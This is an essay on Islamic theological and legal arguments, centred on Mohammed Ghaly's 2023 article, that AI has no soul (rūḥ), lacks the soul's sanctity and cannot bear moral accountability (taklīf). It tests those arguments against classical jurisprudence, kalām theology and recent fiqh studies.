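# The Islamic Argument That AI Has No Soul (Rūḥ) and Cannot Be a Full Moral Agent

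## What are the soul and moral accountability in Islamic thought?

Some Muslim scholars hold that God alone gives a being its soul (*rūḥ*), that no machine has one, and that AI therefore lacks the moral status the soul gives humans and animals. They also hold that a machine cannot be a moral agent, because among visible creatures only living human beings answer to God for what they do. The concepts behind this argument are many centuries old and grew out of debates about Adam, unborn children and sinking ships. Mohammed Ghaly, who directs the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) in Qatar, published the fullest version of the argument in 2023.

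Philosophers distinguish moral status from moral agency. A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. It is a moral agent if it can act rightly or wrongly and others can hold it responsible. A newborn has moral status but is not yet a moral agent. In the Islamic tradition, the soul matters mainly for moral status, while moral agency depends mostly on a separate concept, *taklīf* (accountability before God).

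### The spirit that God breathes

The word *rūḥ* occurs twenty-one times in the Qur'an. Sometimes it means an angel, usually Gabriel. In five places it appears with a verb meaning "to blow", and three of these concern the creation of human beings. In 15:29 God tells the angels to bow down before Adam once He has shaped him and breathed into him of His spirit. Verse 38:72 is almost identical. A short account of human origins starts with clay, moves to the fluid from which Adam's descendants come, and ends in 32:9 with God shaping the body and breathing His spirit into it. In all three verses, the body is shaped first and the spirit then enters it from outside.

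The translators on Quran.is disagree about what Adam received. Muhammad Asad writes "My spirit", the Sahih International version has "My [created] soul", and al-Hilali and Khan have a soul that God created for Adam. The last two add that the soul was created, which stops readers from thinking that a piece of God entered a human body. Jalāl al-Dīn al-Maḥallī and his pupil al-Suyūṭī guarded against the same reading in the fifteenth century. Their *Tafsīr al-Jalālayn*, a short commentary on the whole Qur'an, says that the spirit makes Adam a living thing and that God calls it His own to honour Adam.

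On that reading, the *rūḥ* is what makes a body alive. But Shabbir Ahmed, whose translation appears under *Surah Sad, Verse 72* on the same site, connects the breath with free will, and some Muslim thinkers have regarded the spirit as the source of human knowledge and moral responsibility. The difference matters because animals can share in a breath that gives life, but hardly in one that gives moral freedom.

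In Qur'an 17:85, people ask Muhammad about the *rūḥ*, and God tells him to answer that it belongs to the command of his Lord and that humans have only a little knowledge. Al-Maḥallī and al-Suyūṭī, in their commentary on this verse, understand the question to be about the spirit that gives the body life, and the answer to mean that God keeps this knowledge to Himself. *Tazkirul Quran*, a modern commentary, interprets "the Spirit" here as divine revelation, which would mean that the verse is not about souls. Sarra Tlili, a scholar of the Qur'an, has argued that the word's plain sense was blown breath, and that later interpreters gradually turned it into a soul, partly because they wanted to set humans above other animals. They cited 17:85 most often, even though it does not explain what the *rūḥ* is. The premise that the *rūḥ* comes from God is therefore fairly secure, but any premise about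 its nature is much weaker.

Scholars still proposed theories about the spirit. ʿAbd al-Raʾūf al-Munāwī, cited in Quran.is' commentary on *Surah Al-Hijr*, counted up to a thousand positions on whether it is a physical thing or a pure essence. The commentator considers all of them conjecture.

Commentators also disagree about how the *rūḥ* relates to the *nafs*, the Qur'anic word for the self or psyche. Many use the two words interchangeably. Others hold that the *nafs* is the *rūḥ* once it has joined a body, and still others that the two are different things. In a report in the collection of the Shīʿī scholar Muḥammad Bāqir al-Majlisī, God first puts the *nafs* into Adam's body, which enables him to stand, hear, see and learn what animals know. God then adds the *rūḥ*, which enables him to tell right from wrong. If this division is correct, the *rūḥ* is close to a moral faculty, and animals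 lack it. Jurists who describe animals as ensouled are using the word more broadly.

The philosophers used *nafs* more broadly still. Mullā Ṣadrā (1571–1640) thought that the soul originates with the body and is at first vegetative, then animal, and only later rational. Some early theologians rejected a separate soul altogether. Whether something "has a soul" therefore depends on which term is meant, *nafs* or *rūḥ*, and which school is using it.

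Ghaly's argument relies on the account of Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), a Ḥanbalī theologian and jurist who wrote a book on the *rūḥ*. He thought the soul was itself a body, though different in nature from flesh. He described it as subtle, luminous, heavenly, alive and in motion. In his account, it pervades the organs as water pervades a rose, or oil an olive. The organs have sensation and move voluntarily as long as they are fit to receive its influence. When they fail, the soul departs for the world of spirits. He claimed the support of the Qur'an, the Sunna (the Prophet's words and practice), the consensus of the Prophet's Companions and reason, though Qur'an 17:85 seems to justify less certainty.

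On this account, sensation needs both a soul and working organs. A perfectly arranged body without a soul would feel nothing and do nothing of its own accord.

### When the embryo receives its soul

Muslim scholars believe that every fetus receives a spirit, as Adam did. Their main evidence is a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) from his Companion Ibn Masʿūd. In the wording of the ninth-century compiler Muslim, available in *Forty Ḥadīth of Nawawī*, a person's creation comes together in the womb for forty days. The embryo is then a clot for a similar period and a morsel of flesh for another, after which an angel breathes the spirit into it. The angel also writes down the person's livelihood, lifespan and deeds, and whether he will be blessed or wretched. The three periods add up to 120 days, and *Advanced human embryo research beyond the 14-day limit* (Ghaly and Abdelalim,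 2024) reports the prevailing view that the spirit enters the fetus at that point.

The rival date, about forty days, draws on another hadith, from the Companion Ḥudhayfa ibn Asīd, in *The Book of Destiny* in Muslim's collection. In it, the angel attends to the womb after more than forty nights. Ibn Masʿūd's hadith can also be read as allowing an earlier date. In Muslim's version, the embryo becomes a clot "in that", and if "that" refers to the first forty days, the stages overlap and the total is shorter.

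About eighty religious scholars and biomedical scientists debated these texts in Kuwait in January 1985, at a symposium of the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences. The Jordanian scholar Muḥammad Sulaymān al-Ashqar pointed out that only one of the many variants of Ibn Masʿūd's hadith puts the breathing of the soul after 120 days. Because many legal rulings depend on the date, he preferred to be cautious and set it only a few days after the fortieth day. Muḥammad Naʿīm Yāsīn, also Jordanian, replied that the variant with three forty-day periods is the most authentic, and that scholars should interpret the others to fit it. Another participant observed that Ḥudhayfa's hadith does not mention the soul, so the angel may come at forty days to do something else. This last reply seems strong, since such a text can hardly date the soul's arrival. Most of those who tied human life to ensoulment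 chose 120 days.

The doctors also disagreed about whether science could show when the soul arrives. Mukhtār al-Mahdī, an Egyptian neurologist, argued that the three periods overlap and total 84 days, because he believed that the brain starts to function in the twelfth week and that this shows the soul has arrived. Nobody took up his proposal. Ḥassān Ḥatḥūt, a physician who placed the start of human life at conception, answered that the breathing in of the soul belongs to the unseen world and that no observation of nerves or behaviour could reveal it.

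The embryo mostly had some protection even before ensoulment. According to Ghaly and Abdelalim, scholars unanimously allow abortion after 120 days only if the pregnancy endangers the mother's life, but they disagreed about abortion before that date. Some, including a number of Ḥanafī jurists, permitted it even without a compelling reason. Others gave the embryo more protection once it had a recognisable human form, with limbs. Most Mālikī jurists forbade abortion at every stage, and the theologian al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) also wanted respect for the embryo from the beginning. Two other overviews also support some protection before ensoulment. *Controversies and considerations regarding the termination of pregnancy for Foetal Anomalies* gives the embryo limited rights during this period, and *Human life cycle and the Beginning of Life* puts the start of respect and protection earlier than the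 soul's arrival at 40 or 120 days.

ʿUmar al-Ashqar, another Jordanian scholar at the Kuwait meeting, argued that the embryo before ensoulment is dead in the Qur'an's terms, but that God still forbids aggression against it and whoever harms it owes a fine. For him the right question was what God permits, and the presence or absence of human life did not decide it. Yāsīn cited a reason jurists had given for such rulings, which is that the fertilised ovum has a certain dignity because it is the seed of a future human being.

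In its final statement, the symposium held that the embryo deserves respect (*iḥtirām*) once it settles in the womb and acquires a greater sanctity (*ḥurma*) when the soul arrives, whether that happens at 40 days or 120. A soul therefore sharply raises a being's protection but is not the only possible ground for it. Even before ensoulment, though, the embryo is protected largely because it is on the way to becoming an ensouled human.

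### The sanctity of the soul

In *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, the soul matters mainly as a reason for treating some creatures better than others, and less as a theory of what people are made of. The jurists' term is *ḥurmat al-rūḥ*, the sanctity of the soul. Their manuals explain it with the example of a ship that will sink unless the crew lightens it. The crew throws the goods overboard first, however valuable, and then the animals if that is not enough. Humans have the strongest claim to stay.

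The example sets an order of priority that does not follow price, but it does not make animals equal to people. Jurists allowed humans to use animals for their own benefit, and an owner could sell, lease or pledge one. But the owner had to feed and care for it, and a judge could punish anyone who attacked its life without authority. Some jurists considered the duty to care for an animal stronger than the duty to care for a slave, because a slave could complain and an animal could not.

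Pre-modern Islamic law also treated slaves as property, but jurists still attributed human dignity to them and forbade their masters to harm or overwork them. Being owned therefore did not remove a creature's sanctity, though property such as houses, ploughs and ships had no sanctity to lose.

Jurists usually grouped plants with inanimate objects, as things without a soul, but some proposed a separate class for them because they are alive. In both classifications, a plant has life but no *rūḥ*. The jurists' "soul" therefore cannot simply mean life, even though the commentators describe the *rūḥ* as what makes a body live. Ibn al-Qayyim's signs of a soul, sensation and voluntary movement, fit the jurists' classification better.

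### Accountability before God

*Taklīf* comes from a verb meaning to lay a burden on someone. The burden is God's commands, and a person who bears it must answer to Him for whether they obey. The commands cover worship, including the five daily prayers, and conduct towards other people. Scholars sort human acts into five classes according to what *taklīf* demands: obligatory, recommended, permissible, reprehensible and forbidden.

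A person who bears *taklīf* is called a *mukallaf*, the nearest Islamic term to "moral agent." But a *mukallaf* is responsible first to God, with reward and punishment in the next life, whereas philosophers usually define a moral agent without mentioning God.

The legal theorist al-Zarkashī (d. 1392) discussed the conditions for *taklīf* at length, and they always include being alive and being human. The standard list adds maturity and a sound mind, so small children and the insane bear no *taklīf*. Scholars generally accept an exception to the requirement of being human, because *taklīf* also applies to angels and to jinn, the invisible beings of the Qur'an. Within the visible world, the mainstream position is that only humans bear it.

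*Ahliyya*, or legal capacity, is a separate concept. Jurists divide it into the capacity to hold rights and duties and the capacity to perform valid acts. A baby, for example, can inherit a house but cannot sell it. Its property rights begin years before its duty to pray.

Jurists disagreed about whether slaves had the capacity to own property. Some held that a slave could never own anything, so all his earnings went to his master. Others held that because a slave was human and alive, he could in principle own property if his master consented. This second group thus based the capacity to own on two of the features that *taklīf* also requires.

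In the jurists' usual classification, the soul, its sanctity and accountability fall out like this:

| Being | Has a soul (*rūḥ*) | Has the soul's sanctity (*ḥurmat al-rūḥ*) | Bears *taklīf* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal | Yes | Yes, below humans | No |
| Plant | No | No | No |
| Tool | No | No | No |

Animals have a soul but no *taklīf* (moral and legal obligation). If a ship must be lightened, gold is thrown overboard before a goat because the goat has a soul, but the goat has no duty to pray and commits no sins.

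## How do scholars in Qatar argue from the soul to the status of AI?

The jurists who ranked a goat above gold never had to rank a machine that talks. Ghaly (2023) tried to do so in *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. He is a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. He studied at al-Azhar in Egypt and at Leiden in the Netherlands, according to the biography for his talk *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*. He directs CILE, a centre that opened in 2012 to study Islamic legislation and ethical thought, with an emphasis on applied ethics.

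The article is about work, and it discusses machine minds only because machines now do some of that work. Ghaly presented an earlier version at a workshop in Delft in September 2022. He asks whether the Islamic tradition regards work as good in itself, which professions it permits, and what the parties to a working relationship owe one another. The soul matters mainly to the last question, because what an employer owes a robot depends on what kind of thing a robot is. He generally favours AI at work, with precautions, and finds no insurmountable barrier to it in the tradition.

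### From the soul to the tool

Ghaly does not number his steps, but his argument about moral status runs roughly like this:

1. Jurists divide creatures into ensouled beings, meaning humans and animals, and non-ensouled beings, meaning everything else.
2. Only God can give a being its soul. No human skill can do it.
3. No authoritative scholar known to Ghaly, early or modern, has counted anything beyond humans and animals as ensouled.
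4. An AI system, even in a humanoid robot, is neither a human nor an animal.
5. AI systems therefore belong among the non-ensouled beings.
6. *Ḥurmat al-rūḥ*, the sanctity of the soul, protects only ensouled beings.
7. AI systems therefore lack that sanctity. They are tools with a commercial value, which people may buy, lease, borrow or give away.

The second step is the most theological, but it does not show that machines have no souls. Parents cannot breathe a soul into a fetus either, and on the traditional view every fetus receives one. The argument excludes machines through its third step, which relies on the precedents of houses, ships, minerals and farm tools. None of these ever did anything that might have given a jurist reason to reconsider.

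Ghaly writes cautiously that "no claim can be made" that AI systems have souls, which is weaker than saying that God could never give them one. Like Ḥatḥūt at the Kuwait symposium, he treats ensoulment as a metaphysical matter. If this is right, we have no more reason to believe that an impressive robot has a soul than that a crude one does. Ghaly accepts that modern robots, unlike older machines, "think" and make decisions, but he denies that this puts them in a different class.

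Ghaly also leaves consciousness out of the argument. He mentions that future systems might be sentient or self-aware, declines to discuss this, and classifies them as non-ensouled anyway. Someone who thinks the capacity to suffer gives a being moral status will object that sentience should be considered first. The omission is also awkward because Ghaly relies on Ibn al-Qayyim, who traced sensation to the soul. On Ibn al-Qayyim's account, a machine that really felt pain ought to have a soul. Ghaly could reply that no machine feels pain, but then his argument would depend on whether machines are sentient.

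### Slaves, animals and ploughs

Slaves and animals were property but had claims on their owners, so the fact that people own robots does not settle whether robots have claims. Writers outside the Islamic tradition had already compared robots with slaves and animals, and Ghaly asks whether AI could also belong to this middle category. He wants to find out what role the soul played in the old law of slavery, and he says he is not defending that law or applying it to modern debates about human and animal rights.

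Islamic law required a master to maintain a slave and the slave's spouse and children, even when illness permanently prevented the slave from working. One reason was that master and slave are both servants of God, who is the real owner of all property. Donors could set up endowments for the welfare of animals, and attacking animals without authority was punishable, even in some situations of war. Ghaly traces the slave's protection to human dignity and the animal's to its soul. A robot also has an owner, but it has neither the human dignity nor the soul that limited an owner's power over slaves and animals.

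He supports this with contracts for cultivating land, which could involve a free worker, a slave, an animal and a plough. Jurists accepted that the plough could do the most important part of the job and be the most expensive item in the agreement, but they still did not give it a standing equal to the animal's. This is good evidence that usefulness never raised a tool's standing, and a robot would not raise its own by outperforming its human colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about sentience, because nobody thought the plough could feel anything.

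Ghaly's conclusion resembles that of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose essay "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) he discusses in a note. Bryson argues that robots are objects to which people owe nothing, and that nobody should make them human-like, since people will inevitably own them. Ghaly agrees that they are objects, but he thinks a virtuous person will still treat them well, and he does not share her objection to robots that look human.

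However, the non-ensouled beings are a mixed class that includes ploughs, mosques, the moon, usually trees, and now chatbots. Ghaly expects the benefits of AI to disrupt the old division between ensouled and non-ensouled beings, and he calls for finer categories among the non-ensouled. He does not expect anyone to argue seriously that robots have souls. He also does not think it would help to put plants in a class of their own, as some jurists did, because he knows of no one who gives AI the standing of a plant.

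The tradition does offer some material for finer distinctions. It bases a thing's value on its benefit, which need not be financial. The philosophers al-Tawḥīdī and Miskawayh discussed the companionship people can feel with a tree or a spot in a mosque. Shāfiʿī jurists recommended condolences for anyone who had suffered a significant loss, whether of an ensouled being or a thing. By that rule, a person who grieves for a discontinued chatbot might deserve condolences, but the chatbot itself would have no claim to sympathy.

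Ghaly does not say what the new categories should be. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) suggest some criteria in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Yaqeen Institute. They want jurists to examine whether AI systems are mere tools or have features that call for new legal treatment. They suggest considering how autonomously a system decides, how predictable its outputs are, whether it changes its behaviour as it learns, and whether it can produce results that its programmer neither intended nor could foresee. They do not include having a soul among these criteria. A jurist could accept Ghaly's classification and still use the criteria to distinguish an AI agent from a plough.

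### The robot imam

All of this concerns what people owe to machines. Elsewhere in the article, Ghaly takes up the separate question of whether a machine can itself have duties, using the example of a robot built to lead Muslims in their daily prayers.

Ghaly says that such a robot would be unfit to be an imam, though he grants that it might know the Qur'an by heart and recite it better than many human imams. Prayer is a duty under *taklīf*, and a robot fails two of the conditions for being a *mukallaf*, since it is neither alive nor human. Ghaly sets aside the exception for jinn and angels, partly because he knows of nobody who has compared robots to them.

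The argument about the imam does not depend on the *rūḥ*. A goat has a soul but cannot lead prayers because it is not human, and the same would be true of a machine with a soul. Either the argument about the imam or the argument about the soul could therefore fail without affecting the other.

Ghaly says that a robot cannot be a *mukallaf* and so cannot be an imam, but he does not explain how the second claim follows from the first. Shāfiʿī jurists allow a boy who understands the prayer to lead it before he comes of age, even though he does not yet bear *taklīf*. For them, at least, the robot's lack of life and humanity must be what disqualifies it.

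Other religious tasks do not raise the same difficulty. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, an AI service whose pilot version could answer roughly two hundred questions about prayer. A machine can answer such questions correctly without being obliged to pray, although a *mufti*, a scholar who issues religious opinions, does more than give correct answers.

Ghaly combines the two lines of thought in a short passage about errors at work. He writes that robots cannot be liable for the losses they cause because they are not human, and that nobody has to respect their sanctity because they are not animals. The first point concerns agency and the second moral status. He presents both as consequences of having no soul, but animals have souls and are not liable for anything, so his conclusion about liability depends on the requirement of being human.

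### Automata and idols

Ghaly uses the soul to classify robots, while some muftis have used it to forbid making them. Between 2002 and 2013, the fatwa website Islamweb published several rulings against building robots in the shape of humans or animals. Its muftis compared such robots to statues of ensouled beings, which most pre-modern jurists had prohibited.

Those jurists had two main reasons. People might worship the statue, and its maker was imitating the creation of ensouled beings, which belongs to God alone. In a hadith they often cited, God challenges the makers of statues on the Day of Resurrection to bring their creations to life. Jurists either permitted statues of trees, ships or the sun or merely discouraged them. Some also tolerated a human figure without a head, since no one can live without one. Islamweb's muftis similarly advised roboticists who had to build a humanoid robot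 to leave out a part that a living creature cannot live without.

Ghaly objects first that the muftis reported only the majority view of statues. Some Ḥanafī jurists considered statues of ensouled beings reprehensible but not forbidden. The Shāfiʿī jurist al-Iṣṭakhrī (d. 940) thought the prohibition had applied only while people were still close to idol worship. He argued that a permanent ban would have had to cover everything people admire, since pre-Islamic Arabs had also worshipped trees and stones. The reformer Muḥammad Rashīd Riḍā (d. 1935) also tied the ban to the danger of idolatry. Ghaly adds that Muslim-majority countries are now full of statues of national figures, with no sign of Muslims leaving Islam to worship them.

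His second objection is that a robot is not much like a statue. The two have different purposes and roles in society, and robots developed from automata, machines that carry out a sequence of movements by themselves. Engineers in the Islamic world built automata in human and animal form during the same centuries when most jurists prohibited statues.

Ghaly's best example is the Mālikī jurist Shihāb al-Dīn al-Qarāfī (d. 1285), who upheld the prohibition on statues but built automata himself. Al-Qarāfī had heard of a human figure, made for the sultan, that wished its owner a happy morning at the dawn prayer. He made a similar device and added a second human figure, a lion and two birds, but he could not get it to speak. He also built a machine in the shape of an animal that could walk, turn and whistle. Ghaly knows of no jurist who objected, though he concedes that firm conclusions would require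 a thorough search of the literature. The Syrian scholar ʿAbd al-Fattāḥ Abū Ghudda (d. 1997) rejected the comparison with statues and argued that a jurist of al-Qarāfī's quality would never have made something forbidden. That argument relies mostly on al-Qarāfī's character, but the example does show that at least one strict jurist distinguished automata from statues.

The engineer al-Jazarī (d. 1206) provides evidence about what such machines are. His automata included human figures, elephants and peacocks, and he wrote that they moved like ensouled beings. He used words such as "girl" or "boy" for their shapes, but for the devices themselves he used terms for inanimate objects, such as *ālah* (instrument or machine) and *shakl* (shape or model).

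People sometimes called this craft the science of "spiritual" instruments. The Ottoman bibliographer Ḥājjī Khalīfa (d. 1657) explained that the devices entertained the human spirit, so the name need not imply that they had spirits of their own. Ghaly suggests that they entertained people partly by looking alive. Al-Jazarī's vocabulary is still decent evidence that he did not think a human shape and lifelike movement gave a thing a soul. But his machines could not reason or converse, so it is only weak evidence of how he would have described one that could.

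Ghaly and Islamweb's muftis agree that only God gives souls. That belief does not refute the muftis, because a sculptor cannot give a statue a soul either, and jurists still condemned the imitation. So Ghaly has to show that the reasons for the old prohibition do not apply to robots. He makes a strong case about idolatry and a weaker one about imitation. He notes that Islamweb ruled in 2018 that AI does not challenge the belief that only God creates beings with souls. But he leaves open whether machines that resemble people in both looks and cognition will make the religious worry more serious.

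### CILE's wider work on AI

Ghaly blames the robot fatwas on a lack of historical and technical awareness. He proposes the approach used in Islamic bioethics, where religious scholars reason collectively with scientists, as they did in Kuwait in 1985. CILE had already begun to bring the two groups together. Its *International Seminar "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021) announced a meeting in Doha on 18 and 19 May 2021, organised with the university's engineering college and the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence. Technical specialists were to brief researchers in Islamic ethics on their fields and the ethical dilemmas that arise in them. The programme also covered the principles adopted by Google, IBM and Microsoft, by the European Union, and by national bodies in China, the United States and Qatar. The long-term aim was an Islamic ethics of AI that drew on both kinds of expertise.

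The question of human uniqueness became more prominent in September 2024, at an online winter school that CILE ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. CILE (2024) reports that Ghaly spoke there about intellect, the body and *taklīf*. He discussed artificial neural networks, which engineers loosely modelled on human neurons, and asked what they mean for *ʿaql*, the intellect on which religious and moral accountability depends.

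Intellect is a more difficult basis for his argument than the soul, because people can see machines doing more of the things they used to regard as signs of intellect, while nobody can see a machine acquire a *rūḥ*. A sound mind is one of the standard conditions for *taklīf*. If a machine ever met that condition, only the requirement of being a living human would still exclude it, and a critic could fairly ask why that requirement matters so much.

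Samer Rashwani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the same university, based his argument on consciousness. According to CILE's account of his talk, he said that AI lacks consciousness in the human sense and that the ethical instructions it follows reflect its designers' deliberate choices. He wanted AI to remain a tool for ethical reflection, not become an autonomous moral entity. His position sounds close to Ghaly's, but evidence of machine consciousness would count against his premise without affecting Ghaly's 2023 classification.

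CILE has since heard from its critics too. On 28 and 29 September 2025, it held a conference on AI ethics and diverse moral traditions, covering healthcare, security, urban design, finance, work and education (CILE, 2025). A seminar followed on 30 September. The agenda, HBKU's *Seminal Texts in AI Ethics* (2025), lists Ghaly and Rashwani as opening the seminar and the American philosopher David Gunkel as presenting his book *Person, Thing, Robot*. Ghaly cites Gunkel's earlier *Robot Rights*, among other works, for the secular debate about the moral standing of machines.

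CILE also publishes an official journal, the *Journal of Islamic Ethics*, and Ghaly was its founding editor-in-chief. His 2023 article appeared in a different journal with a similar name, *The Journal of Ethics*. No known article in CILE's journal argues from the soul to the status of AI. The journal contributes indirectly, through work on the other beings in the classification.

The most relevant example is Nabil Yasien Mohamed's *Towards a contemporary Islamic environmental ethics* (2025). Mohamed criticises two secular accounts of what humans owe to animals, Peter Singer's utilitarianism and Tom Regan's theory of duties, because neither has a transcendent foundation. He turns to Muslim philosophers of the ninth to twelfth centuries, who thought about animals in terms of their purposes. In his account, God has honoured humans uniquely and created animals for their benefit, but animals also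 have a sacred value. He proposes an ethic centred on God and based on recognising all creatures as God's creation.

That foundation is wider than *ḥurmat al-rūḥ*, because a tree is God's creation even though it has no *rūḥ*. If Mohamed is right, a being without a soul can still deserve some moral consideration. This offers little direct support for the moral status of machines, since people make them, but it weakens any direct inference from "no soul" to "no moral status of any kind".

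### The argument in 2026

Hamad Bin Khalifa University's record of Ghaly's article lists five Scopus citations, which suggests a modest direct influence. Similar ideas appear in other writing, though with a different understanding of the soul. In April 2026, the German research centre BaFID published a summary of a 2025 chapter by Ramy Abdin. According to BaFID's *Between Mind and Machine*, Abdin sees humans as primarily spiritual beings who struggle constantly with the *nafs*, here meaning the ego. He asks whether a machine could ever experience hardship, and whether what engineers call learning is comparable to that struggle. This gives a fuller reason for excluding machines than a list of creatures with souls can, because it identifies something in human life that a machine might lack.

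In *The Illusion of Friendship*, Md Zahidul Islam (2026), of Charles Sturt University in Australia, tries to persuade people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots that a chatbot is neither a moral agent nor a true friend. Most of his case rests on consciousness, intention and accountability, and on an explanation of how language models predict text. He also draws support from the Abrahamic religions. In Islamic theology, he writes, moral status and *taklīf* are inseparable from having a soul (*nafs*), an intentional will and accountability before God.

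That statement combines two claims that Ghaly's article argues for separately. For the jurists, a being can have moral status without *taklīf*, as newborns and animals do.

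## Does lacking a soul rule out moral agency?

Goats and newborn babies have souls but are not accountable to God, so having a soul is not sufficient for moral agency. To infer "no agency" from "no soul", Ghaly needs the converse claim, that nothing can be a *mukallaf* without a soul.

The obvious evidence that moral agency requires a soul is that every *mukallaf* in the visible world has one. But they are all also alive, human and of sound mind, so we can't tell from this which feature matters. Small children and the insane have souls and are exempt only because they lack maturity or a sound mind, which suggests that having a soul isn't the deciding feature. Jurists never had to consider a being that reasoned like an adult but had no soul.

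A defender could instead argue that moral agency requires a soul because it requires life. Al-Zarkashī required a *mukallaf* to be alive. If the *rūḥ* is what makes a body live, then a thing without a *rūḥ* is not alive and cannot be a *mukallaf*. This is probably the best argument for the step, but the jurists considered plants alive without a *rūḥ*. The defender then has to say that *taklīf* requires a richer kind of life, with sensation and voluntary movement, which only a soul can supply. That position is coherent, but it depends on a theory of what souls do that many early theologians rejected.

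### Jinn and angels

Ghaly notes that scholars generally hold that jinn and angels bear *taklīf*, yet he counts only humans and animals as ensouled beings. Taken literally, the two statements imply that some moral agents have no soul.

Ghaly could reply that the jurists were classifying the visible world. They wanted to know which statues a sculptor may carve and what a crew should throw overboard first, a decision that never involves jinn. On this reading, the classification omits jinn and angels without denying that they have souls. The Qur'an even uses *rūḥ* as a name for an angel, so it would be odd to call angels soulless. The reply seems reasonable, and it means jinn and angels do not refute the claim that agency needs a soul.

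But it also makes the classification less useful for showing that machines lack souls. Ghaly counts AI as non-ensouled partly because no authority has ever added anything to the list of ensouled beings beyond humans and animals. If that list was never complete, AI's absence from it proves less. He can answer that the list does apply to the visible world, which includes machines, but it covers only the visible things that jurists knew about.

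Jinn are a bigger problem for the requirement of being human, on which Ghaly's case against the robot imam partly depends. In Qur'an 7:12, Satan, whom another verse counts among the jinn, says he refused to bow to Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God still holds him responsible, so a being evidently doesn't need flesh or human parents to disobey God. Not being human therefore cannot be the whole reason for excluding something from *taklīf*. Machines still differ from jinn in an important way, because in the Qur'an God addresses jinn and tells them what he expects.

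### Moral agents without a separate soul

The history of Islamic theology gives a better reason to doubt that agency requires a soul. Mariam al-Attar, a scholar of moral philosophy and theology, outlines it in Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* (2026). Like Tlili, she takes the Qur'an's *rūḥ* to be breath. In the eighth century, practitioners of *kalām*, or speculative theology, began to argue about free will. The Muʿtazilites, a school that put great trust in reason, held that humans have power over their own acts. Theologians then had to say whether this power belongs to a soul, an organ or the whole body.

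Most early Muslim theologians identified the human being with the body. They explained the world in terms of atoms and their properties, and they rejected a soul that could exist on its own. The Muʿtazilite Abū al-Hudhayl (d. 841) defined a human being as this visible body with its particular structure. Al-Ashʿarī (d. 936), whose followers formed the rival Ashʿarite school, accepted the same definition.

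ʿAbd al-Jabbār (d. 1025), a leading Muʿtazilite, argued at length that the whole composite body is what lives and acts. To him, assigning life and power to anything else was like treating blackness as something that could exist without a black object. He understood the *rūḥ* as breath, which is not itself alive but which a body needs to live, just as it needs blood and a suitable structure.

According to al-Attar, he cared less about what humans are made of than about what makes someone a moral agent. He defines a moral agent (*mukallaf*) as able, knowing, perceiving, living and willing. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article from the American University of Sharjah, quotes his reasoning that God imposes an act only on someone who can produce it, knows how to carry it out and can direct it one way rather than another, and that only a living being can be capable of anything. The definition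 doesn't mention a separate soul or being human, so jinn and angels seem to fit it without a special exception.

In the late eleventh and early twelfth centuries, Ashʿarite theologians, including al-Ghazālī, changed their view of the soul and adopted a dualism of body and soul. They were probably influenced by Ibn Sīnā (d. 1037), one of the Muslim philosophers in the Greek tradition, who had long thought of the soul as incorporeal and nobler than the body. Ghaly relies on Ibn al-Qayyim's idea of a luminous soul, which came later.

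The conditions for *taklīf* seem to have changed much less. ʿAbd al-Jabbār discussed life and knowledge in the eleventh century, and al-Zarkashī still discussed life and a sound mind in the fourteenth. Muslim theologians had a working account of moral agency before most of them believed in a separate soul, which is good evidence that the account does not depend on such a soul.

A defender of Ghaly could point out that ʿAbd al-Jabbār still made the *rūḥ*, which he understood as breath, a condition for life, and life a condition for agency. A robot does not breathe, so it would not be an agent. But a robot also has no blood, and few people would want to base moral responsibility on blood. Breath matters in ʿAbd al-Jabbār's account because a human body stops acting without it. If something could know, choose and act without breathing, his followers would have to decide whether it was alive in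 the relevant sense or whether capability did not require life.

Al-Attar instead writes that moral agency belongs to humans and not to robots, however useful or advanced they become. In her view, a person has thoughts, emotions and identities, and relationships with nature, society and the self. People are also vulnerable, with needs that must be met to survive, and this is why they have rights that machines lack. But vulnerability bears on moral status rather than agency, since a goat is vulnerable too and is not a moral agent. She bases agency on dispositions and abilities, which can exclude only machines that lack them. So her exclusion of all robots, however advanced, goes further than ʿAbd al-Jabbār's definition, unless she thinks no machine could ever count as living.

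She adds that this is no more a problematic "human exceptionalism" than echolocation is "bat exceptionalism". The comparison is a fair answer to the charge of arrogance, but it gives less support to the claim that machines will never be agents, because dolphins also echolocate and engineers have built sonar.

### Reason, will and discernment

Recent legal writing mostly reaches Ghaly's verdict by pointing to abilities that AI lacks. *Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on Responsibility* (2021) discusses programs that learn, adapt, interact with users and turn goals into tasks. Engineers call these programs "intelligent agents". The paper keeps that phrase out of its title because it considers the phrase question-begging, holding that such a program is unconscious and undiscerning no matter how intelligent it is. The objection to the phrase is fair, but "no matter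 how intelligent" also assumes that no amount of intelligence would ever amount to discernment. Shāfiʿī jurists who let a boy lead the prayer once he understands it judge him at least partly by what he can do.

The best evidence of what jurists now think comes from a Malaysian study, *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed thirty-three papers on AI from a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Doha in May 2025. The contributors included muftis, jurists and academics. Eight papers dealt mainly with legal capacity, and all eight denied that AI is a *mukallaf*, on the grounds that it lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness.

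One of the eight papers was more open than the rest. It set out three possible positions: AI has no legal capacity at all, it has a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or it might achieve the capacity to perform valid acts in certain contexts. The law might then recognise AI's acts in managing property or carrying out automated contracts, but not acts that require intention and moral awareness, so this paper too excluded AI from *taklīf*.

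Ashaari and colleagues criticise most of the papers for writing about "AI" in general. They think it is reasonable to exclude narrow systems, which perform specific tasks and have no will or self-awareness. They say artificial general intelligence could show critical thinking, moral awareness and even self-awareness. Yet they conclude that it could not be a *mukallaf* either, because it would still be a human creation without a *rūḥ* or religious *taklīf*.

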